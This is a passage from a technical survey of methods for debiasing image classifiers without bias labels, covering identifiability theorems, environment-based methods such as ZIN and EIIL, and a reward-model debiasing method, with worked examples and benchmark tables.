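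This shows that a network can still learn to recognise shape from images without exceptions, but not that it would ignore a misleading colour. The second classifier also learns the shortcut from the original images, and the test contains only digits in one neutral colour, with no green zeros. The method was less impressive on BAR, where Duboudin and colleagues describe the link between action and place as strong but not absolute. It scored 54.4%, compared with 54.3% for LfF and 49.1% for ordinary training.

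DebiAN also can't find a bias that has no exceptions in the data. Li and colleagues give the example of a face dataset in which every woman has long hair, so the discoverer has no short-haired women to put in a second group. The remedies are to collect images that conflict with the bias, create them with an outside model, as BiasEdit does, or add an assumption about the bias, as Chroma-VAE does.

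### Wrong labels that look like conflicts

If someone labels a red zero as "four", the prediction of a model that relies on colour won't match the label, just as it won't for a correctly labelled green zero. The relative difficulty weight depends on the given label, so it can't distinguish an unusual example from a mislabelled one. Duboudin and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of labels in common image datasets are wrong. At that rate, wrong labels would outnumber the conflicting examples in most of the benchmarks.

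In a hypothetical set of 10,000 coloured digits, 1% are conflicting and another 2% are aligned but mislabelled. The correctly labelled images have the same probabilities as in the earlier LfF example. Both models give each mislabelled image's wrong label a probability of 0.02, so their losses are equal and the image's weight is 0.5.

| Kind of image | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
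|---|---|---|---|
| aligned, correct label | 9,700 | 0.054 | 74% |
| conflicting, correct label | 100 | 0.81 | 12% |
| aligned, wrong label | 200 | 0.50 | 14% |

The weighting raises the influence of the conflicting images from 1% to 12%, but it also raises the influence of the wrongly labelled images from 2% to 14%. Neither colour nor shape can explain why a red zero is labelled "four", so the main model has to memorise the image. If the main model's probability for the wrong label rises to 0.95, the image's weight rises to 0.99. In DisEnt, swapping then pairs the zero's shape with many colours and keeps the label "four".

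Ahn and Yun (2022) measured the effect in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* by assigning random labels to 10% of the training images. Coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10 had a conflict ratio of 1%. On BFFHQ, they made gender the class and age the bias, the reverse of the usual roles. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt | JTT | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
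| Colored MNIST | 39.2% | 29.9% | 31.5% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.4% | 24.5% | 22.5% | 23.8% | 26.1% |
| BFFHQ | 71.4% | 54.4% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 75.2% |
| BAR | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 62.3% |

LfF did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets, and DisEnt did worse on three. JTT also emphasises a first model's mistakes, but it still improved accuracy on digits, so wrong labels don't harm all such methods equally.

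Even 1% of random labels can ruin training. Duboudin and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour always matched their shape, in both the training and test sets. LfF scored 63.9%, while ordinary training scored 99.2% and DisEnt 99.1%. DisEnt avoided the drop, but colour was a reliable cue in this test, so the score doesn't measure whether its features were separate.

Removing the wrong labels first does not solve the problem, because most methods for finding them also look for examples that are hard to learn. When Ahn and Yun ran several such methods on coloured digits, the methods removed nearly all the wrong labels but also many of the valuable conflicting images. Giving the conflicting images 50 times their normal weight protected them, but this required knowing which images they were.

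DENEB, the method in the last column of the table, avoids using the given label to choose examples:

1. Train a biased model mainly on images with a low loss, which are probably aligned and correctly labelled.
2. For every training image, compute the entropy of that model's prediction, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. The entropy is high when the model is unsure.
3. Train the final model on batches that favour images with high entropy, using GCE to limit the influence of wrong labels.

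A mislabelled red zero looks like a typical zero. If the biased model gives "zero" a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.14, regardless of the label. A green zero has the shape of one digit and the colour of another. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, so DENEB selects the green zero about five times as often as the mislabelled red one. In the example with 10,000 digits, the conflicting images would rise from 1% to about 5% of the training batches, while the mislabelled images would stay at about 2%.

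DENEB works only if its biased model has learned enough about shape to be uncertain when shape and colour conflict. A model that used colour alone would confidently classify a green zero as a seven, so the entropy of its prediction would be low. LfF, by contrast, needs a biased model that ignores shape. DENEB's advantage was also small outside the coloured digits and BAR. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it beat ordinary training by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

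### Symptoms and remedies

A user can find some of these failures without bias labels, for example by looking at the most heavily weighted images. Most of the other checks need a small test set with bias labels.

| Failure | Visible symptom | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The class is as easy to learn as the bias | The bias branch predicts the class well on unbiased images, and debiasing does worse than ordinary training. | Take pseudo-labels early in training, or keep the ordinary model. |
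| There are several biases | Accuracy is high for one kind of conflict and very low for another, or varies widely between runs. | Use DebiAN for unknown biases, or GMBM if labels for each bias are available. |
| Class and bias share the same evidence | Removing the bias lowers class accuracy, and the bias branch responds to both attributes. | Collect more conflicting examples and look for cues that depend only on the class. |
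| There are no conflicting examples | The biased model fits every training image, and no group of images has high weights. | Collect or generate conflicting images, or add an assumption about the bias. |
| Wrong labels look like conflicts | Many of the most heavily weighted images have wrong labels. | Correct those labels by hand, or select images by entropy as DENEB does. |

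## Can intrinsic features be identified at all without bias labels?

Better algorithms can fix some of the failures above, such as biased models that memorise too much or weights that favour mislabelled images, but no algorithm can fix the next one, because two different situations can produce exactly the same training data.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half the images in a dataset are labelled 0 and half are labelled 1. Each image shows a round or angular shape in red or green. Round and red usually go with 0, and angular and green with 1. The shape matches the label in 90% of images and the colour matches it in 95%, independently of each other.

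| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with the label | agrees | 85.5% |
| agrees | disagrees | 4.5% |
| disagrees | agrees | 9.5% |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0.5% |

Two different worlds could produce the table above. In World A, shape defines the class. An annotator labels each image by its shape, with a 10% error rate, and a printer then picks the colour that matches the recorded label in 95% of cases. In World B, colour defines the class. The annotator labels each image by its colour, with a 5% error rate, and the printer picks the shape that matches the recorded label in 90% of cases.

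Now suppose the printer's habits change, so that in new images the accompanying attribute agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Classifier | New images in World A | New images in World B |
|---|---|---|
| uses shape | 90% | 10% |
| uses colour | 10% | 95% |
| uses both, guesses when they differ | 50% | 52.5% |

An algorithm that receives only images and labels gets the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier in both. If that classifier uses shape, it fails in World B, and if it uses colour, it fails in World A. More images of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same four percentages more precise.

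*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) turns this argument into a theorem. For any learning algorithm, there is a problem on which some classifier would always be 90% accurate, but the algorithm does no better than chance on some test data. In the proof, both features agree with the label 90% of the time in training. At test time, the bias feature can agree with it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Two binary features allow 16 classifiers, and only the one that copies the intrinsic feature beats 50% at both extremes. If the two features swap roles, that classifier scores 0% at one extreme.

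### What breaks the tie

Ordinary training uses colour in this example, because colour predicts the label correctly in 68% of the images where colour and shape disagree. Using colour is correct in World B. LfF is designed to use the other attribute, so if its biased model learns colour first, its main model should learn shape, which is correct in World A.

The network would learn colour first in either world, because the images and labels are the same. How fast it learns each attribute depends on the pixels and the architecture, so learning speed can't show which attribute the annotator used. LfF treats colour as the bias only because it assumes, without deriving this from the data, that the bias is easier to learn than the class.

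The role-swapping experiments of Nam and colleagues support the premise in one respect, since the biases that harmed ordinary training were the ones that were easier to learn. But the researchers already knew which attribute was the class. Someone who doesn't know that can't tell whether an easily learned attribute is a harmful bias or an easy class.

Other methods use different assumptions to tell intrinsic features from bias features. Chroma-VAE assumes that the bias takes less information to encode than the intrinsic features, and GRASP assumes that the pretrained model assigns low probability to the unwanted persona. *Let Samples Speak* proves that distances between feature vectors can separate the rare examples of a class from the common ones, provided the bias features are strong enough. Its method leaves out any class where it finds no such separation.

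The usual Colored MNIST is easier than the two-worlds example because its labels are not noisy. The shape agrees with the label in every image, while the colour agrees in 99% of them. If we assume that the class-defining attribute always agrees with the label, the 1% of conflicting images rule out colour. However, this is an additional assumption that real datasets with labelling errors may violate, and it does not help if no images conflict.

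### Two impossibility theorems

The best-known result of this kind comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to give each factor behind an image, such as an object's colour or position, a separate entry in the latent vector. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this separation from images alone.

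Suppose two independent, normally distributed factors, z₁ and z₂, generate the images. One can define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

If z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, u₁ and u₂ do too, and they are also independent. A generator that first converts u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ would produce the same images. But changing u₁ alone changes both z₁ and z₂, so a vector that separates one pair must mix the other. A method that uses only images can't determine which pair is the real one.

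The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors completely without changing their joint distribution. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors.

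The theorem does not fully cover two-branch debiasing because it assumes independent factors and no labels, while DisEnt has class labels and two correlated attributes. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that fits this case better. It shows that data with class labels always has another division into intrinsic and bias features that would generate the same images and labels.

Their proof constructs the second world by treating the bias feature, say colour, as the cause of the label. If 95% of red images have the label 0, it randomly assigns each red image the label 0 with a probability of 95%. It then draws a shape from the distribution of shapes among images with that colour and label. The resulting data have the same distribution as the original, but colour now defines the class.

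The same problem arises with graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example in which swapping the intrinsic and bias parts of each graph leaves the training set unchanged. In its experiments, two methods designed to separate the parts without further information did worse than ordinary training.

### Environments and ZIN's two conditions

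Knowing where each image came from can help distinguish the intrinsic attribute from the bias attribute. Suppose the dataset combines two equally large collections, and the bias attribute predicts the label more reliably in one than in the other. The table shows how often each attribute agrees with the label.

| Collection | World A: shape | World A: colour | World B: shape | World B: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
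| first | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| second | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| combined | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The combined data are still the same in both worlds. But anyone who knows which collection each image belongs to can see that colour varies in World A and shape varies in World B. Researchers call such collections environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 method, uses them to look for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment.

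Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, works when nobody has divided the data into environments but each image has some auxiliary information Z, such as a date or a location. The method learns a rule that uses Z to assign images to environments. With R for the average loss, Φ for the features and f for a shared classifier, the objective is

R(f, Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(f, Φ) − R_k(f_k, Φ)],

where R_k is the contribution of environment k to the loss and f_k is a classifier trained for that environment only. If f_k does better than f, the features relate to the label differently in that environment, and the penalty in brackets is positive. The features and the shared classifier try to make the objective small, while the assignment rule tries to make it large.

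ZIN can identify the intrinsic features under two conditions, alongside some technical assumptions:

1. Once the intrinsic features are known, no environment made from Z gives any further information about the label.
2. For every bias feature, at least one way of making environments from Z changes how well that feature predicts the label.

In World A, knowing the collection as well as the colour reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.29 to 0.23 bits, so the second condition holds for colour. Given the shape, the uncertainty stays at 0.47 bits whether or not the collection is known, as the first condition requires.

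The first condition protects the intrinsic features. If Z were the label itself, the rule could put all the zeros in one environment and all the ones in the other. A constant prediction would then be perfect within each environment, so the method would penalize shape too and might discard it. Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises if the rule can freely assign each training example to an environment based on its image and label. The training set therefore cannot serve as its own auxiliary information.

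Without the second condition, the method would keep the bias. If colour agreed with the label 95% of the time in every possible environment, the method would never penalise colour, and adding it to the features would reduce the loss.

The graph paper points out that one can't verify these conditions without further assumptions, so a user has to argue for them from knowledge of how the data arose. Lin and colleagues recommend using information that is related to the label only through the intrinsic features, or not at all. It must not be a direct cause or effect of the label.

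They tested this on satellite data, classifying land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy, ZIN with climate data 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. They think climate data did worse than latitude and longitude because it violates the first condition, since climate helps predict the land cover itself.

On CelebA, the class was smiling and the bias attribute was gender. ZIN didn't receive the gender labels but could use up to seven other annotations, such as blond hair, a big nose and high cheekbones. Worst-group accuracy was 47.6% for both ordinary training and ZIN with one annotation, and ZIN reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on the true gender labels reached 75.0%.

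ZIN comes quite close to using bias labels here. Hair colour correlates with gender in CelebA, so seven such annotations may together amount to a rough gender label. High cheekbones could also be an effect of smiling, which would violate the first condition. A date or location that a camera records automatically is much further from a bias label, but it works only if the bias varies with it.

Even true environments do not always single out one set of features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under two conditions similar to ZIN's, a set of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. Such a set can still include irrelevant features, so one has to look for the smallest. It is also hard to test whether a set qualifies. Two natural tests with a nominal error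 rate of 5% wrongly rejected valid sets 49% and 100% of the time.

### Guessing the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), tries to find environments from the images and labels alone. The method, EIIL, starts with a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way. It then divides the training set into two environments so that the relationship between the reference model's features and the label differs as much as possible between them, and gives these environments to IRM or Group DRO.

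If the reference model uses only colour, the best division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In World A, these are the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, so the division is as useful as bias labels. In World B, EIIL would make the same division, but the second environment would consist of the annotator's mistakes. IRM would then reject colour, the attribute that defines the class.

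Lin and colleagues tested this with two versions of a two-class dataset of coloured digits. In the first, shape defines the class and agrees with the label 75% of the time, while colour agrees 85% of the time. In the second, colour defines the class, but the percentages are the same. In the test images for each version, the attribute that doesn't define the class agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

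| Method | Shape defines the class | Colour defines the class |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| highest possible with the intrinsic attribute | 75% | 85% |

Every method that was not given environments failed on one of the two versions, and only IRM did well on both. LfF failed on the version that should fit its assumption, probably because a quarter of the labels there are wrong and mislabeled examples look like bias-conflicting ones.

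Creager and colleagues had already found that EIIL depends on its reference model. They kept shape as the class and colour as the bias, but varied the share of wrong labels. With more than 20% wrong, ordinary training relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With fewer than 10% wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed, although ordinary training did well. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level, but building that model requires knowing that colour is the bias.

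The reference model does not have to rely entirely on the bias. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. EIIL worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, which fits the assumption that networks learn the background first.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) derives two requirements for inferred groups. The relationship between the bias and the label must differ between the groups, and the groups must be balanced with respect to the labels. The paper shows that existing methods can violate both.

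### How much the environments must differ

Environments that barely differ are of little use. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simplified linear model to analyse how much environments must differ. They measure the difference with γ, which reflects how far the average bias features for given intrinsic features shift between environments.

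In the model they use for this question, each bias feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple can vary between environments. If it is the same in all of them, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the intrinsic features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m γ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is the number of intrinsic ones, and m is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data requirement. With less than half of the critical amount, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice that amount, the error can shrink steadily as the data grow.

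This formula applies only if every part of the bias varies. If colour changed between environments but background didn't, γ could be large and the background would still look intrinsic. The general guarantee requires at least one more environment than bias dimensions, so 17 environments for 16 dimensions. Fewer can be enough if the bias has a simpler structure.

Experiments on synthetic data agree with the theory. The data had 20 features, 4 of them intrinsic, so picking 4 at random would identify 20% of the intrinsic features on average. Accuracy was 20% at γ = 0.1 and 100% at γ = 0.6. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 70% to 100%.

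The tests on images are harder to interpret. With more varied environments, IRM's worst-group accuracy on coloured digits rose from 61% to 84%, but ordinary training also improved, from 54% to 76%, even though it doesn't use environments. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting had a weaker bias, which makes the task easier for any method.

Data can contain enough information to identify the intrinsic features even if no practical algorithm can find them. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the intrinsic direction, but the only known method for finding it tests an exponentially growing number of candidates. For comparison, there are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, and about 10^42 ways to choose 40 from 200. In their synthetic experiments, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the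 best fast method.

The computational result depends on an unproven assumption. The construction hides one predictive direction among many features, assumes that no fast algorithm can find it, and adds a single bias feature that varies between environments. Zhou and colleagues state that this assumption does not follow directly from the standard hardness conjectures that motivated it. The bias feature is easy to detect, so the difficulty lies in finding the predictive direction. The result therefore shows that debiasing can be hard because the underlying prediction problem is already hard, but it does not show that separating bias from class causes the difficulty.

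Fast methods are enough in several easier cases, such as when the correlation between each bias feature and the label visibly changes between environments. Zhou and colleagues place Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly in this category. They suggest measuring how much these correlations vary before attributing poor results to the algorithm. If the correlations vary little, collecting data from a different kind of place usually helps more than collecting more of the same data.

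An environment label takes much less work to collect than a bias label, because one label such as "hospital 3" can cover thousands of images and nobody has to name the bias. But someone has to choose environments in which the bias varies and the meaning of the class stays the same. If researchers make the environments from the bias attribute itself, as in the CelebA test of IRM, they are still using bias labels.

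### A proxy for the bias

A second option is to record something that varies with the bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, which learn from human choices between answers and then score new ones. Developers use these scores to train language models. A reward model may learn to reward length, or agreement with the user, instead of quality.

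The method needs a surrogate S for every training example, such as the answer's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. The theory assumes that hidden variables generate the text, and that the text determines their values exactly. A hidden variable is bias-free if it is independent of S, and biased otherwise. The main theorem guarantees that one can recover all the bias-free variables together, up to a reversible transformation, if S influences the biased variables strongly enough that any event that depends on them has a different probability for at least two values of S. Two values of S are enough, whereas an earlier theorem needed more than twice as many values as there were biased variables.

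The theorem's definition of "bias-free" is seriously restrictive because it requires independence from the bias. If helpful answers tend to be longer in the training data, helpfulness is not independent of length, so it does not count as bias-free. The method can then discard part of the helpfulness signal it should keep and still satisfy the guarantee, as with the independence penalties for two-branch encoders.

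The method, CARD, trains a VAE on the text, penalizing any dependence between S and the bias-free part of the latent vector. It then trains the reward model on that part only. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83.

Ng and colleagues also tested it on two text datasets. In the first, they added "Yes, you are right." to many of the preferred answers when the user's stated opinion was correct, and to a few of the rejected answers when it was wrong. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They then varied the strength of these links in the test data, and the table gives each method's lowest accuracy across those strengths. CRM is an earlier method that penalises dependence on the bias.

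| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| random scores | 49% | 49% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but 60% is only 11 points above random scoring. Much of the gain on the shoe reviews also seems to come from the VAE rather than the split, since a reward model trained on the whole latent vector, including the biased part, reached 55%. The split had a clearer effect on a separate measure of reliance on the concept, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The encoder and decoder were BERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a modern reward model.

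The surrogate is in effect a bias label for each example. A program can often compute it, such as when the bias is length or a fixed phrase, but someone must first suspect that particular bias.

A second theorem replaces the surrogate with several human labellers. It assumes that each person's scores are a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and that these weights vary enough. The theorem shows that the variables shared by the labellers can then be identified. For example, if one labeller uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared variables are 3 and 4. The shared variables are the intrinsic ones only if every labeller uses all the intrinsic variables and no bias affects every labeller. If all the labellers preferred longer answers, length would be classed as intrinsic. This version needs a record of who gave each judgement, but no bias labels. The experiments test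 only the version with a surrogate.

### Knowledge about the class

The remaining options supply information about the class, not the bias. Like Debias in Destruction, Puli and colleagues' method trains a biased model on corrupted images that keep the colour but not the shape.

One can then weight each original image by P(y) / P(y | corrupted image). In World A, this gives a weight of 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 to images whose colour matches the label and 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 to the rest. The two groups then have equal total weight, so colour no longer predicts the label. Puli and colleagues prove that the weighted data match data without the bias if the corruption removes all information about the intrinsic features beyond what the bias gives, and keeps all information about the bias that helps predict the label. No image needs a bias label, but the user must know to destroy shape and not colour, which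 requires already knowing that the data come from World A.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single word, the name of the superclass, to distinguish intrinsic features from bias features. The superclass is the broader category to which the classes belong. In the paper's example, every waterbird in the training set is over water and every landbird is over land. The images and their 0 and 1 labels would be the same whether the task was to classify birds or backgrounds, but the superclass would be "bird" for one task and "background" for the other.

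SupER uses a VAE to divide the latent vector into a relevant and an irrelevant part, each with its own classifier. CLIP produces a map of the image regions that match the superclass, such as "a bird". Training pushes the relevant classifier to depend on those regions and the other classifier to depend on the rest. Only the relevant classifier makes the final predictions.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on two versions of Waterbirds. Group DRO is the only method listed that uses bias labels for training.

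| Method | 5% conflicting images | No conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

When no image's background conflicted with its class, SupER beat Group DRO by 23 points. Bias labels add no information in that case because the class label already determines the background label, but the superclass still adds some. SupER also came close to the 83.0% that ordinary training reached on images with the background removed. With 5% conflicting images, JTT and Group DRO did better than SupER.

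The superclass resembles a bias label less than any surrogate does, because one word covers the whole dataset and choosing it doesn't require suspecting a particular bias. But SupER also relies on CLIP's ability to locate that category, and the choice of word matters. In a test on dog breeds, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points on average.

Knowing the superclass does not show which of two attributes is intrinsic when both belong to it, such as the shape and colour of a digit or the age and gender of a face. Liu and colleagues prove that when either of two relevant features could be the true one, a linear model does best in the worst case by using both, provided the signal is strong enough. If the two features vary equally and have correlation ρ in training, the extra error is 2 / (1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the true feature were known. This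 factor is about 20 at ρ = 0.95 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.
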